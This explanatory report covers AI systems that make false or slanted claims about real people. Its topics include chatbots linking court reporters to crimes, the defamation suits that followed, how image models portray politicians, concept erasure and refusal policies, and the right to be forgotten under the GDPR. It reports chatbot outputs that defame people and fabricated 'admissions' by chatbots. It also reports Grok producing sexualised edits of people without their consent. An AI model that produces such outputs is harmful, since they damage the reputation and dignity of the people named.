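A model may learn that a name and a crime go together without learning who did what, which would explain all three cases. Bernklau similarly believes that the accusations stem from his decades of reporting on abuse, violence and fraud trials.

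A model learns the link between a name and a crime more easily than the person's role because every story repeats the link, however the reporter words it. The role may depend on a single verb, as in "Hood reported the bribes" and "Hood took the bribes." In a byline, the role depends on where the name appears on the page, and web pages often lose their layout when developers turn them into training text.

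If a reporter writes three stories about each of 500 trials, her name is on all 1,500 stories, while each defendant's name is on three. Her name therefore appears near words such as "convicted" 500 times as often as any defendant's. German newspapers also tend to withhold defendants' full names, which can leave the reporter's as the only complete name in the article. None of the stories would describe her, because reporters seldom write about themselves, so a model's training data would contain a great deal about crime near her name and almost nothing about her job.

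The press does describe whistleblowers, so Hood's case needs a further explanation. Suppose that coverage of a scandal names ten people: eight defendants, the judge and the whistleblower. A model that retained only the link between these names and the scandal can do no better than guess "defendant", which is right for eight of the ten. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will be wrong about the whistleblower every time. The wrong answer about Sarita Adve's academic society seems to have arisen in a similar way, from what was typical of her profession.

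Pronouns are the likely source of confusion about Keene. Articles about *Black Bird* discuss two male prisoners, so readers need the preceding sentences to know who "he" is in a phrase such as "he is serving a life sentence". A system that summarises extracts from several pages may attach the phrase to whichever man the user asked about.

The fine-tuning experiment on Brennan Holloway, an invented person, supports part of this, since flat denials still left his name linked to the word "dentist". By the same reasoning, every article about Copilot's mistake puts Bernklau's name beside the crimes again, even though it clears him. But the experiment also gives a reason for doubt, because the model mostly learned that Holloway wasn't a dentist. Coverage of Hood stated his role plainly, and a model that had read enough of it might have described his role correctly.

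### Namesakes and invention

Chatbots also confuse people who have the same name. The Decoder's writer had seen Perplexity, an AI search service, mix up the biographies of namesakes. Google's AI Overviews made a similar mistake with two German publishers, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When users searched for either name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, an AI Overview falsely said the company was known for dubious business practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*, a Munich court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud.

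This explanation fits the three people less well. A single namesake of Bernklau's would have to be an abuser, an escaped patient and a dishonest undertaker, but a court reporter's archive is much more likely to contain that mixture. The false answer about Hood placed him in the right scandal, so ChatGPT had identified the right man. Keene and Hall have different names and share only a story.

Models do make up crimes, so plain invention is harder to rule out. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google over answers from its chatbots. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion on the suit, lists 22 statements from between August and October 2025 that Starbuck says are false and that Google does not defend as true. They include a 2001 assault conviction, accusations by a non-existent ex-wife, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck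 also alleges that the systems made up sources. ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as a child murderer, though he had apparently attracted no press coverage that could explain the story.

Even in Starbuck's case, one false claim does not look random. Four of the 22 falsely place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta's chatbot had already made the same claim, and he sued Meta first. Two companies' models are unlikely to have invented the same event independently. Both had probably learned to associate conservative activists with the riot, and where they lacked information about him, they produced a detail typical of the group.

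The three cases cannot show how common any of these mechanisms is, and selective reporting may explain part of the pattern. Journalists are more likely to report on a chatbot that accuses a court reporter of the crimes he covered than on one that invents a theft by a plumber, because the first makes a better story.

Researchers could measure the effect by asking a model about 1,000 court reporters and 1,000 sports reporters, all with rare names so that the model is unlikely to confuse them with other people. If the model wrongly described 30 of the court reporters as offenders but only two of the sports reporters, its general tendency to make things up would account for about two of the 30 errors, and crime coverage for most of the rest. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would help separate errors learned in training from errors made in reading web pages. The same design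 would work for judges, witnesses and victims. With a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo, researchers could also count how many training documents state each person's role and check whether errors are rarer for people with more of them.

### What a defamation claim has to prove

Defamation law gives people a remedy against false statements that damage their reputation. Judge Meghan Adams lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law: the statement is defamatory, someone other than the plaintiff received it, it refers to the plaintiff, the recipient would understand it as defamatory, and it caused injury. Lawyers call the second element publication, and showing the statement to one other person satisfies it.

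American public figures suing for defamation must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule protects newspapers from being ruined by an honest mistake about a politician. It is difficult to apply to a chatbot because no employee reads an answer before the user does.

Plaintiffs don't have to explain how the error arose, so a court can decide a case like Keene's without choosing between the explanations above. But the cause may affect whether the company could have prevented the error. For instance, if a system cites a page that contradicts its answer, the company could have checked the answer against the page.

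### A journalist who did not believe the answer

The first of these suits to reach a judgment was *Walters v. OpenAI*, in the US state of Georgia. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link. After further requests it produced a false summary, which described Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, as the group's treasurer and accused him of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit made no such accusation, and Walters had never been the group's treasurer.

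Riehl had a copy of the real document. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it, the ABA Journal reports. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor harm.

The lawyer Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, illustrates the reasonable-reader rule, which is older than chatbots, with a parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine about the preacher Jerry Falwell. Falwell lost his libel claim because the jury concluded that nobody would read the ad as fact. ChatGPT's answer was not a joke, so Cason relied on its context instead. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists four facts she stressed: ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors,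 he had the real complaint, and he soon recognised the answer as fabricated.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. Cason replied that Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. The law professor Eric Goldman reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). If other courts accept that, public figures will find it very hard to win a lawsuit over a first false answer.

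Hardly any of the four facts would apply to someone who asks a chatbot who Martin Bernklau is. That person has no court file to compare with the answer. Misattribution may also be more convincing than pure invention, because a quick search would show the name and the crime together. Someone who looked up Brian Hood and saw headlines about the bribery scandal might take them as proof and read no further.

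### Companies that had received complaints

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, and the two sides announced a settlement in August, before any ruling. Under the settlement, he would advise Meta on political bias and false answers in its AI. They did not disclose any payment.

He sued Google that October. According to Reuters (Brittain, 2025), Google accused him of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the false statements and said he had not named anyone who was misled. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a spokesperson who attributed most of the allegations to Bard, an earlier chatbot, and said Google had dealt with those errors in 2023.

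Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. She did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Whether an AI system's output can be defamatory also remains open, because Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it can.

Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Google's disclaimers might matter later, but she did not yet know their wording or which users had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck described two people who had approached him about accusations they had seen in Google's AI, and Adams held that he did not have to name them yet.

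Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted that it had sent false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people like him. Adams would not rule out that these admissions were accurate before the parties had exchanged evidence. But a language model can generate an exact figure without access to user records, and it has no general ability to inspect why its developers built it as they did. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these suits, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that such supposed admissions are "red herrings", and Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on the word of a system he accused of constantly making false statements.

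Volokh gave more weight to Starbuck's complaints to Google. Starbuck had posted about false answers in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee had corresponded with him before resigning. Starbuck then wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. All 22 statements in the suit came after those letters. If the letters described the same falsehoods and the people responsible for the system ignored them, Google may have known that its answers were false, which Walters could not show about OpenAI.

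Starbuck must eventually show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the particular people responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. Neither side has given the court the letters, so Adams does not know what they contained. She noted that nobody has settled how the actual malice requirement applies to a system that a large team builds and runs, and she would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing its output.

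Keene's suit raises the same issue in federal court, where surviving a motion to dismiss is harder than in Delaware. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) covers the decision. Google had argued that its Overviews were starting points for research and carried a warning that AI "may include mistakes". According to Bot Mutiny, Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and found that the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared.

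Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. He says he complained to Google three times between May and summer 2025, and that the company apologised privately for an unknown error. He alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026. As of 15 October, Google had not answered the amended complaint.

In both suits, it will matter whether the company can stop such answers once it knows about them. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no binding rule requiring that at this stage. In earlier cases, a fix was possible but not always reliable. OpenAI made an old version of ChatGPT return an error instead of describing Hood, which also suppressed true information about him. Copilot's false statements about Bernklau came back within days.

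Surviving a motion to dismiss is weak evidence that the plaintiff will win. Walters's case survived one in January 2024, according to his lawyers' brief to Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), but he lost sixteen months later.

### Harm, cost and removal

Walters could show little harm because the only person who read the accusation knew it was false. Starbuck says that he fears attacks on his family and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Google argued that Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of damage. Adams replied that emotional distress counts as damage there, so Starbuck's claim could proceed under either state's law. Companies can often point to lost money. Wolf River Electric, a solar firm in Minnesota, claimed $24.7 million in damage after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The only ruling in that case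 so far is procedural and returned it to a state court in January 2026.

Legal fees can end a claim before a judge considers any of this, and they were the main reason Hood dropped his. Bernklau sought criminal charges, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to act because no real person had written the accusations. 報新聞 had checked five disputes by 15 November 2026, including Hood's, Walters's and both of Starbuck's, and none had ended in an award of damages.

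An order to remove the statement may be more useful to someone in Bernklau's position. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that, in the case of the two Munich publishers, the court issued a temporary injunction against Google and held it directly responsible for what its Overviews stated. Google must remove the false statements or pay a fine, and it plans to appeal.

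## Named people in image models

Many of the captioned pictures of politicians and celebrities that image models learn from come from the press. An editor can portray someone in a particular way just by choosing a photograph for its expression, clothes, companions and background. Good evidence shows that models can learn such patterns, but there is much less evidence about what today's image generators draw when a user types only a name.

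### The Donald Trump neuron

Some of the earliest evidence comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in January 2021 that matches pictures with captions rather than generating pictures. One of its networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's numbers match those of its own caption better than those of other captions. The picture-caption pairs came from across the internet, including news sites.

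*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines individual neurons, the units inside CLIP's image network, whose outputs are high for some pictures and low for others. To find out what a neuron responded to, the researchers looked at the pictures that raised its output most, generated artificial pictures to raise it further, and showed the network images of written words. Some neurons responded to a single public figure. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found such a neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

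The researchers then collected about 650 pictures that produced outputs from very low to very high. A person sorted the pictures into categories without seeing the outputs. Among pictures with outputs more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump.

The neuron responded strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Donald Trump. It also responded to "Make America Great Again" hats and references to "The Wall", and more weakly to his colleagues Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its lowest outputs came from pictures of Martin Luther King Jr., rainbow flags, the video game Fortnite and musicians such as Eminem. The sorted set contained only four pictures about black and gay rights, so the researchers took twenty more from Google Images. These reliably produced outputs about three to six standard deviations below zero.

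In another test, they searched for photographs of eleven people, each "giving a speech at a microphone", to keep the scene similar while varying the person. The outputs roughly followed how closely people would associate each speaker with Trump.

The neuron responds to the hats and to Pence, so it recognises more than Trump's face. These links resemble what surrounds Trump in news photographs, where Pence often stood beside him and supporters wore the hats. But memes, merchandise and social media show the same things, so the press can't be the only source. The neuron's low outputs for photographs of King may simply help CLIP to reject captions that mention Trump, since captions of King's photographs seldom do. They don't mean that the model has stored a judgement about Trump and civil rights.

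Goh and colleagues think that chance, the number of pictures of a person and the strength of people's reactions to them affect whether CLIP has a neuron for that person. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. CLIP represents most people it recognises through a combination of neurons. The Trump neuron helps to represent Pence, so one politician's associations can be part of how a model represents another. OpenAI warns in its summary that biases in CLIP would probably remain after fine-tuning.

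### How outlets picture the same politician

The Trump neuron shows what a model associates with a person, but not whether a model can learn a flattering or hostile portrayal. Thomas and Kovashka (2019) tested this more directly in *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*. They collected over a million different pictures from outlets that a media-rating site had classed as left- or right-leaning, and trained a network to tell which side a picture came from. It was right on 71.2% of unseen pictures. Its accuracy on an outlet's pictures fell only slightly when they left that outlet out of training, so it had learned more than the habits of particular websites.

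A second model, trained on the faces of Trump, Clinton and Barack Obama, could alter a photograph so that the face matched that person's average portrayal in left-leaning or right-leaning media. In the far-left versions, Trump looked angry and Clinton looked younger. In the far-right versions, Clinton looked angry and Obama looked confused or embarrassed. All three looked happy or kind in the versions based on outlets that supported their own party.

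This is direct evidence that a model can learn how pictures frame named people. However, Thomas and Kovashka showed selected examples and did not measure how often the alterations worked. They also told the model which side each photograph came from, information that ordinary captions rarely include.

Suppose a friendly newspaper publishes 40 photographs of Lena Marbrook, the invented councillor, and she smiles in 30 of them. A hostile newspaper publishes 60, and she smiles in 12. A model trained on all 100 with only her name in the captions learns a smiling rate of 42%. If the captions also named the newspaper, the model could learn a rate for each, 75% for the friendly one and 20% for the hostile one.

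Differences between outlets may also reflect the events they covered. Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, reduced this problem by comparing pictures of similar events. They assumed that outlets covering the same press conference could choose from nearly the same agency photographs. This provides a baseline of pictures an editor could have used but didn't, which studies of news bias usually lack.

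They used over 60,000 pictures of 30 American politicians, published by 20 outlets between 2011 and 2021. First they trained a model to predict which outlet had published a picture. Then they generated a smiling and an unsmiling version of the same picture and measured how the prediction changed, using Reuters as the neutral reference. In a simplified form, the score is

slant = ln[P(outlet) / P(Reuters)] for the smiling version − the same quantity for the unsmiling version

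If the model assigns Fox News and Reuters equal probability for an unsmiling senator, and assigns Fox News 1.5 times the probability of Reuters when the senator smiles, the slant is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Left- and right-leaning outlets both favoured smiling pictures of politicians from their own side. Trump had the widest differences among Republicans, and Obama, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris had some of the widest among Democrats. The moderates Joe Manchin and Susan Collins had some of the narrowest. The study covers the press, not image generators, but it shows that the pictures available for training vary consistently with an outlet's politics.

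### What a generator draws from a name alone

Image generators do not simply copy the proportions in their training pictures. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, explain that a model needs enough labelled pictures of someone before it can reproduce their likeness, so it is more likely to be able to do so for public figures. A common technique called guidance then strengthens whatever the name adds to the picture. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's text and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

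guided prediction = prediction without text + s × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

Suppose Marbrook is frowning in 60% of her captioned photographs, against 30% for people in general. As an approximation, guidance of strength s weights each kind of picture by its probability with the name, raised to the power s, divided by its probability without the name, raised to the power s − 1. With s = 2, frowning gets a weight of 0.6²/0.3 = 1.2, and not frowning gets 0.4²/0.7 = 0.23, so she would frown in about 84% of the generated pictures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, normally runs at a higher strength than 2, so it could turn a modest slant in press photographs into a strong one.

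This is mostly untested with real people. Recent research has focused on whether generators reproduce a face at all. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,269 names from Wikipedia, along with slightly altered names that were unlikely to belong to anyone famous, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They generated four pictures per name and used face-recognition software to compare them with a real photograph. The likeness tended to be closer for people with more Wikipedia page views, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53 across the models.

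They also devised a test that needs no photograph of the person. If a model has memorised a face, its four pictures should resemble one another. If it invents a face, they should vary more. The software represents each face as a list of numbers e, scaled to length 1, and the spread is

δ = (1/4) Σ ‖e − ē‖²

where ē is the average of the four. If every pair of pictures has a similarity of 0.8, δ is 0.15, and if the similarity is 0.2, δ is 0.6. Combined with a check on whether other names produce the same face, this test told real names from altered ones 79% of the time for the base version of Stable Diffusion XL. Among the more famous half of the names, the figure was 90%.

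The software's scores matched human judgements less closely for women than for men, and less closely for Black and Asian people than for white people.

The two Flux models reproduced celebrities less faithfully than the Stable Diffusion models, and some users suspect that Flux's developer removed names from the captions. Image models may fail to produce a good likeness even of a famous person. In 2024 Elon Musk shared a fabricated picture of Kamala Harris as a "communist dictator", made with his company's Grok generator. It looked almost nothing like her, according to Tangermann's *For Some Reason, AI Generators Are Absolutely Butchering Attempts to Draw Kamala*.

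The closest study of neutral prompts dates from 2024, when the German organisation AlgorithmWatch generated 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament, using prompts such as "X gives a speech to a crowd". Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E consistently drew women politicians as young, white and thin. Men often appeared to be in their fifties, with a beard and a large chin. Some names led to pictures with headscarves, foreign flags or angry faces.

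The generators rarely produced a recognisable candidate, so they were probably working from the sound or origin of the name. For example, they sometimes drew geese for Alexandra Geese. AlgorithmWatch didn't count how often each feature appeared, because it considered automatic tools for judging age, gender and race too unreliable.

Newer studies do count such features, but for groups of people. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, found traditional clothing in 28.4% of pictures of people from 206 nationalities doing everyday activities. *GLEaN* (2026) describes generating over 1,000 pictures for each of 40 prompts, such as "a nurse" or "a felon", and classifying their apparent emotion and age. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this for named people and compare the results with press photographs of them.

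Such a study could start with politicians whose faces a generator reproduces reliably. Researchers would request "a photograph of X" 200 times for each politician and record the expression, clothing and setting. They would then classify a sample of X's news photographs in the same way. With 200 pictures, a smiling rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Four pictures per name would be enough to test likeness, but far too few to estimate how often each expression appears.

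The researchers would also need pictures of "a politician" with no name for comparison. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that image generators produce faces that people rate as more attractive than real ones. This general tendency to flatter could hide a hostile portrayal of a named person. Rewritten prompts are another problem. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) shows a language model expanding "a credit analyst" into a description with an office and a "focused and determined expression" before the image generator starts. Unless researchers turn this step off, they can't tell whether a frown came from the image generator or from the language model's additions.

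A training experiment could test the cause. An actor could play Marbrook in two sets of photographs, one smiling at bus stops and one frowning outside a courthouse. Researchers could train a separate copy of the same open image generator on each set, then request a plain portrait from both. Existing techniques can add a new person to a generator from a few photographs, so the experiment would cost little.

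### Erasing a celebrity's face

Developers who don't want an image generator to draw someone can try to remove that person from the model. This is called concept erasure, and it resembles attempts to make a language model forget someone. Most methods train the generator further so that the person's name produces a different picture. Some steer the output away from the person, and others steer it towards a substitute, such as an ordinary face.

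*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers an image generator away from a named person while protecting the rest of the picture. The generator fixes the layout in its early steps and fills in details later. Steering away from "Donald Trump" from the start may make the picture incoherent, but starting too late changes only fine details. So the method leaves the early steps alone and reverses the name's effect in the later ones.

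Let δ(c) be the difference that a name c makes to the noise prediction, the same difference that guidance exaggerates. For the later steps, the training objective includes

‖new prediction with the name − (old prediction without text − η × δ(c))‖²

where η sets the strength of the push. Training makes this quantity as small as possible. Suppose that for one value in the picture the old model predicts 0.5 without text and 0.7 with the name. Then δ is 0.2, and with η = 1 the new target is 0.3. The name now moves the prediction as far in the opposite direction. For the early steps, the target remains 0.7.

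Two further terms preserve the predictions the model makes without text. These predictions affect every picture. When Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities without the two terms, the model became worse at drawing other celebrities.

The damage may be worst for people who resemble the erased person. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measured how much pictures of four other celebrities changed after two methods had erased Bruce Lee. The table gives the FID, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ, so a lower number means less change.

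| Celebrity to be left unchanged | AdaVD, the older method | CARE, the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Anne Hathaway | 6.39 | 5.07 |
| Melania Trump | 5.08 | 4.37 |

Cruise, the only man of the four, changed most under both methods. This would fit damage spreading through similar faces, but four people are too few to establish it. The paper attributes the damage to the basic facial structure that all identities share. CARE did less damage to the others even though it removed Lee more thoroughly.

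*Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that all but one of the concept-erasure methods it tested had minimal impact on other concepts. It erased only one concept at a time, but a developer protecting public figures might have to erase thousands. Some methods also failed for Donald Trump when the prompt was reworded.

The tests of methods for erasing people from image models are narrow. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) chose celebrities whom Stable Diffusion already drew with over 99% accuracy, according to recognition software. *SPEED* (2025) used prompts such as "a portrait of [name]" and "[name] in an official photo". *TEA* (2026) notes that a method can score well by drawing no face at all, because the software then recognises nobody. TEA's method still produced a face in at least 96.8% of pictures.

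*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested methods for removing only one of two celebrities requested in the same picture. Most of the older methods either failed to remove the target or altered the whole image.

These tests check whether the face is gone but not what else the name still adds to the picture. If a generator with Donald Trump erased produced a stranger in a red campaign hat when prompted with his name, the software would count that as a success, though many viewers would still know whom the picture was about.

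### Refusing requests and changing the rules

A company can also leave the model unchanged and refuse requests for public figures. Refusal is quicker and easier to reverse than erasure, and it need not affect pictures of other people. But blocking a name can also block people who share it. In AlgorithmWatch's test, Midjourney returned nothing for any prompt containing "Trump", a surname many people share. Refusal also works only while the company controls access, because anyone who downloads a model can remove a separate filter. Users can undo erasure too, by training the model on a few photographs of the person.

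OpenAI announced in January 2024 that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including election candidates. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, tested how such rules worked. They turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent them to three text-to-image services every week for 18 weeks.

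OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI 14.8% and StarryAI none. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64%. It returned to its earlier pattern two weeks after the vote. Only three prompts were blocked by the same service every week.

OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it accepted, and only 1% still contained a politician's name afterwards. A request for Tim Walz "passionately campaigning" became one for a "Caucasian male politician energetically campaigning", which removed his name but kept the mood of the headline.

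The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, found something similar when DALL·E drew substitutes for national leaders. It argues that the features DALL·E emphasised reveal how the media portray each leader. The evidence is weak for Joe Biden, because the traits the GDELT Project reports for him, including grey or white hair, a formal suit and a calm expression, would fit many older politicians.

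In March 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rule when it added image generation to GPT-4o. It allowed pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out, subject to its other content rules. Newer tests suggest that refusals remain uncommon across the industry. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) asked 14 generators for images of the actor Daniel Craig, both by name and by description. In 56 attempts, they refused seven times, produced his likeness 19 times, and did neither 30 times.

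Rules about names don't cover users who supply a photograph. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 image conversations with Grok on X and found that roughly 3% produced sexualised pictures of people without their consent. Celebrities made up 23.9% of the targets and private individuals 22.7%. Many of the requests were for step-by-step edits of existing pictures. Erasing a name from the model would do little to stop these edits, because the photograph already contains the face.

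## The right to be forgotten and ChatGPT

Companies that run image generators decide which names to block, but in the European Union individuals also have a legal right to be forgotten. It lets people ask an organisation to erase data about them, or ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages under their name. Judges and lawmakers designed the right for search engines and databases, where records can be found and deleted. A language model keeps no separate record for each person, and regulators disagree about how the right applies to these models.

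### Google Spain

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two short notices of an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. After the paper put its archive online, anyone who searched Google for his name could find the notices, although he had settled the matter years before. In 2010 he asked the Spanish data protection authority to order the newspaper to remove the notices and Google to remove its links to them. According to Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española*, the authority refused the first request and granted the second.

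Google challenged the decision, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) made search engines responsible for the personal data they collect and list. The court reasoned that a search for a name produces a profile of the person that hardly anyone could otherwise have put together. A person may therefore ask a search engine to remove a link from the results for their name, even if the page is accurate and lawful. This removal, called delisting, does not affect other searches, so someone who searched for the auction could still find the notice.

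The request can succeed if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or no longer relevant. The person doesn't have to show that the link caused harm. As the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the ruling, the person's rights outweigh, "as a rule", both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by name. The public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life. A search engine would normally have to remove a link about a private citizen's old debt, but not one about a minister's fraud conviction. Critics objected to the words "as a rule", because human rights law usually gives privacy and freedom of expression equal weight.

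The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, wrote the right to be forgotten into legislation. Article 17 makes exceptions for freedom of expression and information, for archives kept in the public interest, and for research. Article 85 requires each country to reconcile data protection with journalism. A newspaper can therefore usually keep a story online even when Google has to delist it.

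The case made Costeja González's debt famous. He later asked for commentary about the case to be delisted, and in 2015 the Spanish authority refused because the public now had an interest in it. The two notices from 1998 would have had almost no effect on a language model trained on trillions of tokens, but many articles about the judgment mention his name alongside the debt.

Courts are still refining the delisting procedure. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026) reports that a Milan court gave Google until 15 November 2026 to let applicants submit supporting documents and explain its refusals in terms they can understand.

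Delisting does little to keep stories out of training data, because the programs developers use to collect pages don't search for people by name. Owen Tarrask, the invented warehouse manager acquitted of arson, might persuade Google to delist the 90 stories about his arrest and trial. An employer who searched for his name would no longer see them, but a developer could still copy all of them into a training set. A chatbot that searches the web might miss the stories if its search supplier had also delisted them, but delisting would not change the model's weights.

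### Changing the newspaper archive

A court can also order a newspaper to change an article in its online archive. In 1994 the Belgian daily Le Soir reported on a car accident that killed two people and injured three, and gave the driver's full name. A court later convicted him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2023) explains that he had served his sentence and obtained rehabilitation, but a search for his name still led easily to the archived article. Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to anonymise it.

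Hurbain argued that the order violated his freedom of expression. *Case Law Strasbourg Hurbain v Belgium* (Tomlinson, 2023) reports that the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint by 12 votes to 5. The headnote of the court's *Case of Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) lists factors the Belgian courts considered, including the seriousness of the events, the driver's obscurity, and the article's lack of topical, historical or scientific interest. The order did not affect the printed newspaper, and the court did not require publishers to review their archives unless someone asks.

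*European Court of Human Rights*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, criticises the result. The group considers applying the right to be forgotten to press archives akin to rewriting history. The printed copy still has the original text, which partly addresses this criticism, but few readers will visit a library to compare the two versions.

Anonymising a page does more than delisting it to change what future models learn. A developer who copies the page afterwards gets an account of an accident without the driver's name. But copies collected earlier still contain the name, and other websites may too. If 30 newspapers had covered Tarrask's trial, he might have to make 30 requests, and each newspaper could argue that its story still matters.

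### What the GDPR requires of a model

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including false information. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Five provisions are especially relevant to what a chatbot writes about someone.

| Provision | What it requires | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data | The model may give a false answer once and a correct one the next time |
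| Access, Article 15 | Give people a copy of their data | The company may be unable to find every passage about one person |
| Correction, Article 16 | Correct false data and complete incomplete data | No single entry holds the fact |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data on certain grounds | The same weights help to produce text about many people |
| Objection, Article 21 | Stop using the data unless there are compelling reasons to continue | Leaving data out of the next model doesn't change the current one |

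When a clerk corrects a birthday in a customer database, every later query returns the new date, but a language model that usually gives the right date may still sometimes give a wrong one. Developers can warn users about such errors, but a taskforce of European regulators took the preliminary view in May 2024 that warnings alone do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

That principle also offers little protection against framing. A model that emphasizes the accusation against Lena Marbrook, the invented councillor, may write nothing false, because someone did accuse her. She would instead have to ask for erasure or object to the processing, and the company could reply that the public has an interest in the information because she holds public office.

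Article 16 might help Tarrask more. It lets people complete incomplete data, for instance by adding a statement, and "tried for arson" is incomplete without "and acquitted". But nobody can attach a statement to a model's weights. Adding one to the old articles before the next training run might not help much either, since models trained on documents about Ed Sheeran's fictitious Olympic victory mostly learned the story as fact despite the warnings above and below it.

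### No index by person

A complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission led OpenAI to explain what it can and can't do for someone who makes such a request. The commission supervises OpenAI for the whole EU because the company's European base is in Dublin. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which doesn't name the complainant, covers a June 2023 request for a copy of all their personal data that OpenAI had used to train any model, and for the identities of the third parties that had supplied or received it.

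The person found OpenAI's response unsatisfactory and complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023. In April 2024 it passed the complaint to the Irish authority, which wrote to OpenAI that September. OpenAI then supplied a copy of the data it held on the person and more information about training. The person replied that the personal data was still not easily accessible and objected to its use in training.

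In November 2024 OpenAI said that its training data doesn't link information to particular identities and has no index for finding data about a specific person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the complainant. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

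Searching by email address would find almost no news stories about a person, because reporters seldom print the addresses of people they write about. If two of the 100 stories about Tarrask included his address, filtering by it would leave the other 98 in the training set. Filtering by name would catch more, but like any text search for a person, it would also match namesakes and miss passages that use only pronouns.

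The lack of an index is partly a choice. The search tool for the open OLMo models shows that a developer can index its training text by wording. Deciding which matches concern the right person is harder.

The commission asked the complainant to say if they were dissatisfied with this outcome, received no reply, and treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. It therefore never decided whether OpenAI's answer met the GDPR's requirements. By then, almost two years had passed since the original request.

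### A wrong birthday

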